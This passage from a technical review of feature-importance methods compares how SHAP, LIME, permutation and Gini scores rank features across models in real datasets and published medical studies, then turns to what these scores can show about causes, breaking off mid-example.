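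## Comparisons of several models on the same real data

Studies on real data have no known correct answer, so they can only measure how closely importance lists agree. How informative the comparison is depends on the measure of agreement and on whether the study changed the method, the model or both.

### Overlap and rank correlation

Overlap compares only the top k features of two lists. If the lists have s of these features in common, some studies report s/k. Others report the Jaccard similarity, which divides s by the number of features that appear in at least one of the two:

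Jaccard similarity = s / (2k − s)

Two top-ten lists with six features in common score 0.60 on the first measure and 6/14, or 0.43, on the second.

Spearman's rank correlation uses the whole ranking. With n features, and d for the difference between a feature's two ranks,

rank correlation = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. With many features, it is a poor measure of agreement at the top of the list. Suppose two rankings of 50 features are identical, except that the top five in one are sixth to tenth in the other and vice versa. Their rank correlation is 0.99, but they share none of their top five features.

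Overlap ignores order, so higher overlap can also come with lower agreement on order. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) compared the top three reasons that different language models gave for their decisions in two tasks. One task had higher average overlap than the other (0.729 against 0.676) but lower agreement on the order of the shared reasons (0.776 against 0.873).

Overlap also depends on the cut-off. Two random sets of k features out of n share k²/n features on average. Krishna and colleagues note in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) that once k covers all the features, the overlap as a fraction of k is always 1. A reader therefore needs both k and n to interpret an overlap score.

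### One model, several methods

In the bicycle-rental forest of Ewald and colleagues, the top six features by permutation importance and the top six by refit score have four in common. This is weak evidence that the two measures agree, because there are only 12 features. Two random sets of six would share three on average, and four or more 28% of the time.

Ewald and colleagues infer from the difference that the top features by permutation importance tend to share information with other features, or may not be associated with rentals at all. They conclude that the top features by refit score are associated with rentals even when all the other features are known. The second conclusion holds only for the best possible models, and this forest may not be one.

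Raskutti and colleagues compared twelve methods of scoring feature importance on 461 breast tumours from the public Cancer Genome Atlas. A random forest distinguished the 362 ductal tumours from the 99 lobular ones using 300 measurements of gene activity, small RNA molecules and proteins, with a cross-validated AUC of 0.770. The researchers divided each method's scores by their total and ran a principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the methods' scores differ most. MinSHAP gave every feature a score of zero, so the analysis covers the other eleven methods.

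The first component explains 80.1% of the variation. It separates methods that spread their scores over many features, such as correlation and the leave-one-out refit, from methods that concentrate them on a few. Methods that differ in this way can still rank the features in the same order, so the disagreement is weaker than it may seem. For example, if one method gives three features scores of 3, 2 and 1, and another gives them the squares, 9, 4 and 1, the shares are 50%, 33% and 17% in the first list and 64%, 29% and 7% in the second. Standardised coefficients and permutation importance differ by the same squaring in a least-squares model.

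Raskutti and colleagues suggest that the diffuse lists mean most features carry some information about the tumour type. This is plausible for the correlation scores but less so for the refit scores, because half of the features have a correlation of at least 0.72 with some other feature, so many true refit scores should be close to zero. The analysis uses absolute values, so 300 small estimation errors can together make a list look diffuse.

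The second component explains 13.8% and is more informative about individual features. It seems to separate methods that measure conditional association from methods that measure functional dependence. Integrated gradients gave the protein beta-catenin high importance because the predicted probability changes abruptly with it, but knockoffs detected no association with the outcome once the other features were accounted for. The pattern was reversed for one small RNA molecule, which the lasso and knockoffs both ranked highly even though the forest's average prediction hardly changed with it. Both groups of methods gave modest importance to E-cadherin, another protein. Lobular tumours typically lose E-cadherin, and beta-catenin, which binds to it, tends to disappear along with it. That would explain why beta-catenin adds little to the other measurements.

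Not all of the twelve methods used the forest. Correlation, the lasso and knockoffs work directly from the data, and the refit, SAGE and MinSHAP used a separate XGBoost model. Some of the variation may therefore come from the models.

### Several models, each with its own score

Lai and colleagues compared models on three tasks: telling positive from negative Yelp reviews, positive from negative sentences, and genuine from fake travel reviews. Their models included a linear support vector machine (SVM), which has one coefficient per word, XGBoost, an LSTM (a recurrent network) with attention, and BERT. The built-in importance scores were coefficient size, average gain per split and attention weight. They also applied LIME and SHAP to every model.

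For each text, they compared the words with the highest scores. One example is a Yelp review of a burrito restaurant. The table shows how many of the SVM's top ten words are also in the top ten of each of the other models, with the Jaccard similarity in brackets.

| Model compared with the SVM | Built-in scores | LIME for both models |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 6 (0.43) | 7 (0.54) |
| LSTM with attention | 5 (0.33) | 6 (0.43) |
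| BERT | 1 (0.05) | 3 (0.18) |

The review contains nearly 60 different words and punctuation marks, so two random sets of ten would share just under two on average. By their built-in scores, the SVM and BERT agree no better than chance on this review. XGBoost's lists by gain and by LIME share nine words, but BERT's lists by attention and by LIME share only "enough", and its attention list includes a full stop. Lai and colleagues took BERT's attention weights from the token that feeds its classifier. Using other tokens would probably not have helped, since *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) finds that their weights do not necessarily indicate the model's output.

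On the full datasets, post-hoc methods tended to bring different models' importance scores closer together, most clearly with LIME. Lai and colleagues suggest this is because LIME depends only on a model's predictions. But when they compared methods on the same model, LIME and SHAP agreed with each other no more than with the built-in scores. They had also expected the models to agree at least on the one or two most important words, but the overlap there was not much higher than further down the ranking.

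The SVM and the LSTM did not always share more top words when they predicted the same label. They generally did for single sentences. For fake reviews with every method, and for Yelp reviews with LIME, they shared no more than when they predicted different labels, and sometimes fewer. One reason may be that the lists rank words by the absolute value of their scores, so two models can have the same top words, such as "fresh" and "limited", but weight them differently and predict opposite labels.

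The lists of top words overlapped less for longer texts. This is partly due to chance, because two random sets of ten words share five on average in a text of 20 different words, but only one in a text of 100.

The way a study selects words can also exaggerate how much its models agree. *Empirical analysis of binding precedent efficiency in Brazilian Supreme Court* (2024) reports that an SVM, a logistic regression and a random forest gave similar importance to almost every word in a table of legal terms. But the table includes only words that were among the top features of all three models, so any word that one model relied on and another ignored would have been left out.

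### Newer evidence from tables

The experiment by Lai and colleagues is now seven years old, and its models are dated. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) reports a close parallel for tabular data, with four tree models and a logistic regression trained on each of 24 datasets. For each test case that all five models labelled the same way (68% of cases on average), Thackshanaramana calculated the rank correlation between the SHAP values of every pair of models. The correlation averaged 0.68 between two tree models and 0.42 between a tree model and the logistic regression. In 77% of the comparisons, the top three features differed in at least one place.

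Here too, models can agree on the label and disagree on the features. But identical labels are a loose standard of agreement, because predicted risks of 51% and 99% both count as "yes". *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025), a study of models for scene understanding, reports more agreement on feature rankings when the predictions were correct, though agreement stayed low for one of its two types of model.

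Thackshanaramana also examined the Adult Census Income data, where Raieli and colleagues had used a different measure for each model and got very different ranks for "relationship". Thackshanaramana applied SHAP to both models on 200 people with matching labels. XGBoost's main features were marital status, relationship and occupation, while the regression's were education, sex and age. The difference between the models is therefore a likely cause of the disagreement, but the study used TreeSHAP for XGBoost and KernelSHAP for the regression, which may also have contributed.

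With LIME on five of the datasets, the averages were 0.66 and 0.58, so most of the gap between the two kinds of pair disappeared. Thackshanaramana attributes this to LIME's linear approximations, which can leave out the curves and interactions that distinguish a forest from a regression.

Thackshanaramana considers another result the strongest. Two XGBoost models trained on the same cases with different random seeds had a correlation of exactly 1.000, while the correlation between XGBoost and logistic regression was 0.37. This is meant to rule out chance in training as the cause of the difference. But with its default settings XGBoost draws no random samples, so a new seed produces the same model, and the 1.000 is that model's correlation with itself. Neural networks gave a more useful baseline. The average correlation between two of them was 0.55, barely above the 0.51 to 0.53 between different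 kinds of model.

### One method and a baseline from retraining

Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, ran a better-controlled comparison. They predicted whether 5,964 shipments of medical supplies went by air or by land and sea, using a logistic regression, three neural networks, a random forest and gradient boosting. The models' accuracy ranged from 83.3% to 86.8%. They calculated SHAP values for all six models with the same program and settings, and repeated this for 20 rounds of training, each on a different random split of the data.

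They then averaged each model's scores over the 20 rounds. Rank correlations between the models over all 47 features were high, from 0.83 to 0.98, but the average Jaccard similarity of their top fives was only 0.44, or about three shared features out of five. For one pair of models it was 0.11, which means they shared a single feature. The correlations are high because all the models give most of the 47 features very little importance.

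Retraining the same model gave a Jaccard similarity of 0.80 for gradient boosting and 0.76 for the forest, so retraining explains little of the gap between these models and the others. For one of the neural networks the similarity was only 0.38, about as low as between two different kinds of model. If that network had been trained only once, it would have been impossible to tell whether its difference from another model came from the kind of model or from variation between training runs.

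The logistic regression and the two smaller networks relied heavily on the destination, especially Nigeria and Zambia. The tree models and the largest network relied more on quantity, unit price, weight and value. Some of this difference may arise because the table splits the destination into 38 yes-or-no columns, one per country. Scoring the destination as a single feature might make the models' lists of important features more similar.

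Balfaqih and Arief also checked that each list reflects the features its model relies on. Replacing a model's top five SHAP features with their averages changed its predicted probabilities by 18.3 percentage points on average, against 4.7 for five random features. They conclude that the models really use different features. The test supports this, although using averages creates impossible shipments, such as one that goes partly to each of several countries.

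For one shipment of 7,301 test kits to Nigeria, quantity had a positive SHAP value in most of the models, meaning that it pushed the prediction towards air, but a negative LIME coefficient. Both can be correct. Suppose the predicted chance of air transport rises with quantity up to 5,000 units and then slowly falls. At 7,301 units it may still be above average, which makes the SHAP value positive, but it is already falling as quantity increases, which makes the LIME coefficient negative.

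### When one feature produces all the agreement

Mahdian, Ender and Pardy (2026), in *Cross-Model Consistency of Feature Importance in Electrospinning*, compared 21 models that predicted fibre diameter from four settings, using data from 96 experiments. Electrospinning uses high voltage to draw a polymer solution into very thin fibres. Solution concentration had the highest SHAP importance in every model. The average rank correlation between two models was 0.584, which Mahdian and colleagues call moderate agreement.

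All of that agreement comes from concentration. If one of four features always comes first and the other three are in random order, the expected correlation is 0.6. The published means and standard deviations of the ranks are enough to work out how many models put each feature in each place:

| Feature | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution concentration | 21 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
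| Flow rate | 0 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| Applied voltage | 0 | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| Distance to collector | 0 | 2 | 15 | 4 |

Distance is usually third, while flow rate and voltage each come second about as often as last. An engineer who fitted only one model could have concluded that flow rate was the second most important setting or the least important. Mahdian and colleagues rightly warn against redesigning experiments on that basis.

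The cause of the split is less clear. Tree models agreed more with one another than linear models did with neural networks, which suggests that the type of model matters. But the models also differed in accuracy. The best tree models explained nearly 90% of the variance, and the linear models explained clearly less. With 96 experiments, chance could also have decided the order of two settings with similar effects. Refitting each model on resampled experiments would show how much the order varies by chance.

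### When model and method change together

Manoharan and Cleaver (2026), in *Evaluating Deep Learning Models for Multiclass Classification of LIGO Gravitational Wave Glitches*, studied glitches, which are short bursts of noise that disturb gravitational-wave detectors. XGBoost and nine neural networks sorted the glitches into 24 types using nine features, such as duration and peak frequency. For each type, Manoharan and Cleaver correlated each network's feature ranking with XGBoost's. The median correlation across types was 0.72 for NODE, a network modelled on ensembles of decision trees, and 0.66 for a plain network. It was between 0.32 and 0.43 for five attention-based networks, −0.10 for TabNet and −0.13 for DANet.

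The XGBoost ranking came from TreeSHAP and the network rankings from integrated gradients, so the correlations between XGBoost and the networks reflect differences in both model and method. The rankings from the attention-based networks had correlations of about 0.6 to 0.8 with one another. These networks may agree more with each other than with XGBoost because they have similar designs, because their rankings came from the same method, or both.

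The contrast between NODE and TabNet is easier to interpret, because both models' scores came from integrated gradients. Manoharan and Cleaver suggest that TabNet's step-by-step masks lead it to use features in combinations that a single ranking doesn't capture. The ranking may also be unstable, because TabNet's masks changed a lot between training runs in Uçar and Hajiramezanali's simulation. Applying permutation importance to all ten models, with several training runs each, would help distinguish these explanations.

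With only nine features, each correlation is also imprecise. Correlations between random rankings of nine features have a standard deviation of 0.35, so a correlation of 0.35 for one type of glitch could easily arise by chance. The medians over 24 types vary less, but TabNet's median of −0.10 is still about what unrelated rankings would give.

### Agreement on a shared mistake

If very different models rank the same feature first, the result does not depend on which of them the analyst chose. But the number of models that agree can overstate the support for a result when some of the models are similar. The 21 electrospinning models include linear regression and three penalised versions of it, which are likely to produce similar rankings and hardly count as four independent results.

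Flaws in a table also affect every model trained on it. Balfaqih and Arief removed freight cost before training because it directly reflects the mode of transport. If they had kept it, all six models might have ranked it near the top. The rankings would then have agreed more closely but been less useful for understanding how shippers choose between air and sea.

The models in the glitch study may share a mistake of this kind. Peak time is among the most important features when importance is averaged over all ten models. It records the GPS second at which a glitch was strongest, so it is effectively a date. Manoharan and Cleaver take the agreement between networks as evidence that the networks have learned physically meaningful properties. But they split the glitches into training and test sets at random, so both sets cover the same period. If a fault caused one type of glitch for a few weeks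 until engineers repaired it, the date would help every model recognise that type, but would be useless the following year. Training the models on earlier glitches and testing them on later ones would show whether their accuracy depends on the date.

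## How published medical studies have compared importance lists

Medical papers that fit several models often list each model's top features side by side. A few examples can show how researchers read these tables and what mistakes they make, but not how common those mistakes are.

### Blood clots in hospital

*Comparison of machine learning methods for prediction of venous thromboembolism* compares models that predict which hospital patients will develop a blood clot. The researchers trained the models on 132,330 admissions to Vanderbilt University Medical Center between 2018 and 2020, and tested them on 62,546 later admissions. Clots were rare, at 9 per 1,000 admissions in the training data. Every model could use the same 82 features, and all predicted about equally well. On the later admissions, the C statistic, which equals the AUC for a yes-or-no outcome, was 0.894 for logistic regression,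 0.893 for XGBoost, 0.890 for a neural network and 0.886 for a random forest.

The table gives the rank of every feature that reached at least one model's top ten. A dash means the feature is outside that model's top ten.

| Feature | Rank in logistic regression | Rank in random forest | Rank in XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central line | 1 | – | 1 |
| Cardiac arrhythmia | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Fluid or electrolyte disorder | 3 | – | 3 |
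| Low blood oxygen | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Pneumonia | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Weight loss | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| Coagulopathy | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| C-reactive protein | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Pleural disease | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Acute renal failure | 10 | – | – |
| Oxygen saturation | – | 5 | – |
| Temperature | – | 8 | – |
| Chloride | – | 9 | – |
| White blood cell count | – | – | 10 |

The top-ten lists from the regression and XGBoost share nine features, and their first five are identical. The forest's list shares seven features with each of them, far more than the one or two expected if ten features were drawn at random from the 82. But the central line, first on the other two lists, is missing from the forest's, which instead includes oxygen saturation, temperature and chloride.

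The researchers suspect that the forest's way of scoring features contributed to the difference between the lists, but their article states only that the importance measures varied with the R package. Forest software in R can report impurity importance or permutation importance. If the study used impurity importance, its known bias towards features with many values may explain some of the difference. The three features that appear only in the forest's list are all continuous measurements, and so is C-reactive protein, which rises from eighth place in the regression's list to second in the forest's. The features that appear only in the regression's list (the central line, fluid or electrolyte disorder and acute renal failure) are all yes-or-no features. The forest's C statistic was 0.993 on the training data, so its trees also fitted a good deal of noise, which is one source of this bias.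 The bias can't explain everything, though, because pneumonia, another yes-or-no feature, tops the forest's list.

Because clots are so rare, measuring permutation importance by the share of wrong classifications could also leave the order of the list largely to chance. But a mostly random list would not share seven features with the others.

Another possibility is that the forest does use the features differently from the other models. The other models' predicted risks correlated with one another at 0.92 to 0.97, but less strongly with the forest's. Computing permutation importance with log loss for every model on the 62,546 later admissions would help distinguish between these explanations. If the central line then ranked first in the forest too, the original measure would be the likely cause of its absence. The neural network could also be included. The researchers left it out because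 they thought such networks provide no importance scores for individual predictors, but shuffling works for any model.

The researchers expect that a clinician might question why chloride predicts blood clots, and they point out that clinicians must find a model's content believable before they will use it. If chloride's rank comes from the scoring method, clinicians could lose trust in a forest that barely relies on chloride.

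### Knowledge about contraception

Lasong, Kala and colleagues (2026), in *Contraceptive ever-use among women of reproductive age in Northern Ghana*, analysed a survey of women at three public clinics in the city of Tamale. They predicted whether a woman had ever used contraception. Of the 387 women with complete answers, 57% had. The twelve predictors included two scores from 0 to 6, one for knowledge about contraceptives and one for positive attitudes towards family planning. The table shows five of these predictors.

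| Feature | Possible values | Odds ratio | p-value | Gini importance | Rank in forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude score | 7 | 1.53 per point | below 0.001 | 30.01 | 1 |
| Knowledge score | 7 | 1.05 per point | 0.642 | 24.68 | 2 |
| Education above primary | 2 | 2.72 | below 0.001 | 9.43 | 3 |
| Age group | 3 | 0.97 per group | 0.907 | 8.96 | 4 |
| At least one child | 2 | 2.95 | 0.020 | 4.58 | 10 |

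Knowledge has no clear association with contraceptive use in the regression but ranks second in the random forest. Lasong and colleagues suggest that the relationship is curved or depends on other features. For example, knowledge might help only women who also have positive attitudes or contact with a health worker, which a regression without interaction terms would miss. They call the explanation plausible but untested.

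The models' accuracy gives it some support. The forest had an AUC of 0.865 on out-of-bag cases, compared with 0.727 for the regression, so the data probably contain some pattern that the regression can't represent. But this doesn't show that knowledge is part of that pattern. Lasong and colleagues also suggest that the forest may be more sensitive to the score because its ranking doesn't depend on a single linear combination of the six questions. That argument fails because both models received the same total score.

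Correlation between the knowledge and attitude scores could also have made knowledge look insignificant in the regression. The article does not report this correlation, but its other figures suggest that it is small. The confidence interval for knowledge implies a standard error of 0.107. The standard error would be roughly 0.10 even if knowledge were unrelated to every other feature, given 387 women and a standard deviation of about 1.1 points (estimated from the answers to the six questions). A correlation of 0.9 with attitude would have more than doubled it.

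The bias of impurity importance fits the results better. The two scores are the only features with more than three possible values, and together they receive 46% of the total importance. Age group, the only other feature with more than two values, ranks fourth in the forest, although its p-value is 0.907 and the study's lasso model dropped it. Having a child, having a job and being married are at the bottom of the forest's list. About nine in ten women are in the same category for each of these, so splitting on any of them can't reduce impurity much. This is why having a child ranks tenth, even though it has the largest odds ratio in the regression.

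An interaction is still possible, and three checks would help to decide. The first is to add a shuffled copy of the knowledge score to the data and measure its Gini importance. Shuffling keeps the values but makes the feature useless for prediction, so if the copy scored close to 24.68, knowledge's second place would mean very little. The second is to retrain the forest without knowledge and see whether its AUC falls. The third is to add the suspected interactions to the regression.

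Part of the disagreement between the study's lists comes from units. Lasong and colleagues rank the lasso's features by coefficient size, which puts attitude sixth at 0.379, behind education at 0.876. But the attitude coefficient is the effect of one point on a scale from 0 to 6, while the education coefficient is the difference between two groups of women. Multiplying each coefficient by its feature's standard deviation, roughly 1.2 for attitude and 0.45 for education, gives about 0.45 and 0.39. Attitude then ranks first, as it does in the forest.

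The article also labels agreement inconsistently. It describes having a child as significant in both the regression and the forest, although Gini importance has no significance test and the feature ranks tenth of twelve in the forest. Problems with health workers' attitudes ranks ninth, but the article counts it as a disagreement because it has modest importance in the forest and a p-value of 0.957 in the regression.

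### Two scores for the same model

Some studies try to make importance scores comparable before comparing them. In *Early Prediction of Multiple Organ Dysfunction in the Pediatric Intensive Care Unit*, Bose, Greenstein and colleagues (2021) noted that importance was defined differently across their four models. They rescaled each model's scores so that the highest was 100, which put the scores on a common scale but did not change the definitions.

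Ghanem, Bata and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Head and Neck Cancer Risk Stratification*, scaled each model's importance scores to sum to one and used correlations to assess the models' similarity. They followed 157,031 hospital patients in Debrecen, Hungary, of whom 486 developed head and neck cancer. They used a penalised Cox regression (a linear model for the time until an event), a random forest for the same kind of outcome, and XGBoost. Age had a normalised score of 0.047 in the forest, 0.039 in the Cox regression and 0.016 in XGBoost, and the researchers described its contribution as consistent but not dominant.

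They then calculated SHAP values for the XGBoost model, and here age did dominate. Its average absolute SHAP value was about 0.75, compared with 0.20 for sex, which came second. C77, the diagnosis code for cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes, had a higher normalised score in XGBoost (0.074) than age or sex, but came only seventeenth in the article's SHAP list. Both rankings came from the same model, so the change must be due to the measure.

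The likely reason is that few patients have the code, which keeps its average SHAP value low. In one high-risk patient, C77 added 1.52 to the predicted log-risk and age added only 0.64, but age shifts the prediction for nearly everyone. C77 could easily score higher on the built-in measure if that was the average gain per split, a common choice in Python, because a rare but informative code can get a high average from a few very useful splits. Ghanem and colleagues do not name the built-in measure, so this part of the explanation is uncertain. Correlating the three models' normalised scores can't reveal the problem, because it mixes differences between measures with differences between models.

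Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Development and external validation of an interpretable deep learning model*, give a cleaner comparison. They trained a TabNet on 453 liver cancer patients to predict harmful immune reactions in the first three months of treatment, and tested it on 201 patients from other hospitals, where its AUC was 0.78. They then ranked the features of this one network by mask weight and by SHAP:

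| Rank | Mask weight | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | CD4/CD8 ratio | CD4/CD8 ratio |
| 2 | Immunoglobulin G | Immunoglobulin G |
| 3 | Albumin | Albumin |
| 4 | Platelets | Age |
| 5 | CD19-positive B cells | Platelets |
| 6 | Neutrophil-to-lymphocyte ratio | CD19-positive B cells |
| 7 | Age | Cancer stage |
| 8 | Cancer stage | |

The first three features are the same in both lists, and age moves from seventh to fourth. Pan and colleagues treat the lists as aligned, which is fair for the top of the ranking. This agreement makes it less likely that the network's later layers cancel what the masks select, but a second training run could still produce a different ranking.

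The neutrophil-to-lymphocyte ratio ranks sixth by mask weight, but the article's list of 51 predictors includes neutrophils and lymphocytes only as separate counts. A mask can give weight only to a column that the network receives, so either the list or the ranking must be wrong.

Pan and colleagues also retrained the network using only the ten features with the highest SHAP scores. The AUC in the other hospitals fell only from 0.78 to 0.75, so those ten contain most of the usable information. But many of the 51 features overlap, so a different ten might have done as well. Retraining with several random sets of ten would show how much the SHAP ranking helped.

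### How practitioners deal with conflicting explanations

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. All of them used methods such as LIME and SHAP to explain single predictions, and 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction. Twenty-one had often seen the methods disagree.

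All but one of the participants said that importance values from different methods are not directly comparable, because LIME gives the coefficients of a linear model while SHAP divides up a prediction. They looked instead at whether the methods chose the same top features (21 participants), put them in the same order (18) and gave them the same sign (19). Two methods that measure different things can correctly give different orders, and even different signs, though many participants seem to have expected the methods to agree on top features, order and sign.

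One participant described two explanations of a refused loan, one in which a past bankruptcy counted towards the refusal and one in which it counted against it. The participant would trust the prediction if given the first explanation but not the second. This tests whether the explanation is plausible. If the model had learned to treat bankruptcy as a good sign, the second explanation would be correct, and the participant would need to know about it.

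In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which one they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. Both samples are small, and neither study included medical researchers or lists from different models. But the results suggest that people can know the values are incomparable and still not know what to do next.

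### Counting votes across models

Medical researchers often respond to conflicting lists by looking for features that rank highly in all of them. Ahn, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Large Language Model Few-Shot Learning for Predicting Individual Treatment Response*, using data from 73 autistic adults in a trial of a mindfulness app. The outcome was whether a person's score on an anxiety questionnaire fell by at least seven points. They fitted six models and examined regression coefficients, Gini importance, XGBoost's gain, TabNet masks and SHAP values. They recognised that Gini importance and gain are often incomparable. They therefore focused on features that scored highly across models and repeated splits of the data, to avoid reading too much into any one result.

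Anxiety at the start of the trial had the largest coefficient in the regression. Individual questions from the anxiety questionnaire took the top five places by SHAP in the forest, and four of the top five in both XGBoost and TabPFN. Ahn and colleagues argue that such consistency separates true clinical signals from the artifacts of one algorithm.

This makes it less likely that the result is an artifact of the algorithm, but it could still come from how the study defined its outcome. The lowest possible anxiety score is 20, so a person who starts at 25 cannot improve by seven points. People who fill in the first questionnaire on an unusually bad day also tend to score lower the second time. Any good model would therefore probably rank initial anxiety highly even if the app had no effect.

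Age had a p-value of 0.02 in the regression but was not among the top SHAP features of the other models, so Ahn and colleagues sensibly advise caution. The p-value is also doubtful, because the article gives a t-value of −3.70 with 71 degrees of freedom, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.0004. With 4 degrees of freedom, the same t-value would give about 0.02, so the reported p-value may come from comparing the coefficients of five cross-validation fits. Those fits share most of their training cases, so the test would show that the coefficient was stable in this sample, not that age predicts how other people respond.

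In their study of liver transplants in São Paulo, de Oliveira and colleagues warned against comparing coefficients with SHAP values, but they still counted how many of five models had each feature in their top ten. MELD (the severity score) and total ischaemia time appeared in all five lists, and height, age and diagnosis each appeared in four. They concluded that the recurring features are robust predictive signals and not artifacts of particular models.

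If each model had picked ten of the 77 features at random, the expected number of features on all five lists would be 0.003, so chance in the rankings alone would not produce this result. But the models were trained on the same patients, so an accidental association in that sample could put a feature on all five lists. The logistic regression and the support vector machine also share nine of their ten features, so the second list adds little information to the first. The two gradient boosting programs share only four, although they work similarly, which suggests that many of the lower places on their lists are unstable.

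Agreement among five models does not make a feature a strong predictor. MELD comes first on every list, but used alone on the patients from 2022, it had an AUC of only 0.558 (95% confidence interval 0.489 to 0.613). The five full models reached only 0.579 to 0.599, which means they could barely tell survivors from other patients.

Ghanem and colleagues also counted how often each feature was among the most important in their three models. Age, sex and C77, the code for cancer in the lymph nodes, got the highest possible score. Two parts of the study's design made agreement between the models more likely. All three models used the same 91 features, which a penalised Cox regression had already selected, so the forest and XGBoost could not rank anything that regression had excluded. C77 also probably often entered the records while doctors were already investigating the head and neck cancer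 that the models were meant to predict, a possibility that Ghanem and colleagues raise themselves. When they removed C77 and three other suspicious codes, the C statistic of XGBoost fell from 0.916 to 0.882, and those of the other two models fell by slightly more.

"Important in every model" means only that the feature ranks high whichever of these models the analyst chose. The finding is more convincing if the models are of different kinds, predict well on new patients and still rank the feature near the top when trained on other samples. If the scores also come from different measures, a feature that ranks high on all of them probably matters in more than one sense. All the models may still be relying on a diagnosis that leaked into the input data or on the way the study defined its outcome.

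A feature's absence from one list is harder to interpret than its presence on all of them. It may be missing because a nearly identical feature was listed instead, because the measure was biased against it, or because it ranked eleventh instead of tenth. In the Vanderbilt study, pleural disease is on all three lists, in ninth, sixth and ninth place. The central line is on only two, but ranks first on both. Counting how many lists include each feature would put pleural disease ahead of the central line, although the only list that omits the central line may have used a measure that favours continuous features.

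## What importance scores can and cannot show about causes

In two of the three Vanderbilt lists, a central line was the top predictor of blood clots. Anyone with a copy of the model can test whether changing the central-line entry from "yes" to "no" would cause it to predict a lower risk. But the model alone can't show whether patients would have fewer clots if doctors placed fewer central lines. A catheter can itself cause a clot, and doctors also tend to place central lines in very sick patients, who get more clots anyway. The model's score combines both sources of risk.

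### Changing an input to the model

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) treats the first question as itself causal. It distinguishes a patient's true features from the values entered into the model. Entering a different age doesn't change the patient's actual age or the other entries. Answering the question therefore requires knowing only that the model's inputs cause its output, not how age, blood pressure and disease affect one another in real patients.

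They use this to decide how SHAP should treat left-out features. If an experimenter sets the inputs in a set S to fixed values and leaves the others alone, the others keep their usual joint distribution. Hence

average output after setting the inputs in S = average of f(x_S, X_rest)

where the average runs over the usual values of the remaining inputs. This is marginal averaging. Conditional averaging can credit a column that the model never uses, as in the earlier example with duplicate columns.

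Janzing and colleagues also compared the two kinds of averaging on linear models, and marginal averaging had smaller errors. But they defined a feature's true contribution as its coefficient times its distance from its mean, which is exactly the marginal SHAP value for a linear model. That definition almost guaranteed the result, so the test adds little support beyond their argument about inputs.

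Marginal SHAP is often called "interventional SHAP", a name that is easy to misread because the intervention changes only the model's inputs. Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026) point out in *FADO* that this matches an intervention on the real features only if no feature has a cause in the causal graph. If weight affects blood pressure, for example, changing a person's weight also changes their blood pressure, but changing the weight entry in the model's input leaves the blood pressure entry the same.

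### What SHAP can miss about the model itself

Many users want to know how a model responds to small changes in a particular case, such as whether the predicted risk would rise or fall if this patient's creatinine were slightly higher. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP can be useless for this. The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if the scores for a case add up to its prediction minus the average prediction. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

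Completeness means that SHAP values must add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. If creatinine is a model's only feature, its SHAP value is that whole difference. For a patient whose predicted risk is 30% when the average is 20%, creatinine gets +10 points, whether the risk curve is rising, flat or falling at this patient's level. The score compares the patient's prediction with an average that depends on the whole curve, so it doesn't show how a small change in this patient's creatinine would change the predicted risk.

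The theorem extends this to many features. Take any two ways a model could behave near the case, such as rising and falling. A rich enough class contains a model of each kind that gives the feature the same score. Any rule for telling the two kinds apart from the score alone must therefore satisfy

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where the two terms are the rule's worst rates of correct answers for the first and second kind of model. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both and does just as well. The theorem requires some reference cases outside the stretch in question, and a class that contains functions made of joined straight pieces, as moderately large neural networks do. Linear models are exempt, because their SHAP values reveal the coefficients.

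Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at typical models, because a worst-case theorem doesn't show how often SHAP misleads in practice. One simple family has the form ax² − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. If x has a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.75, the SHAP value at x = 1 is a/4 − 1, while the model's slope there is 2a − 1. They have opposite signs when a is between 0.5 and 4, which happens in 31% of draws.

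They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 test cases per dataset, they moved single features up and down by up to 10% of their range. They checked whether the scores could predict the direction of the change in output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME did much better on some but not all of the tables, and no method did well on the images.

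SHAP compares a prediction with the average and isn't meant to describe the effects of small changes, but people do interpret it that way. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival.

Their alternative is to change the inputs and rerun the model, the same principle as the tests that switch off attention layers. Suppose the output changes by at most L units per unit of input, and the analyst wants to detect a change of at least ε when the input moves by up to δ. With n random trials,

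chance of detection = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five trials give a 92% chance of detecting that a model is sensitive to a single feature. There are no false alarms, because an insensitive model never produces a change. Ten features that may matter only in combination, such as the pixels of a watermark, require roughly 20,000 trials. This is feasible for most models, but the number of trials grows exponentially with the number of features.

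### One association, three causal structures

A complete description of the model would still leave the second question open. Suppose smoking, U, stains people's fingers, X, and damages their lungs, Y:

X = U + e and Y = U + e′

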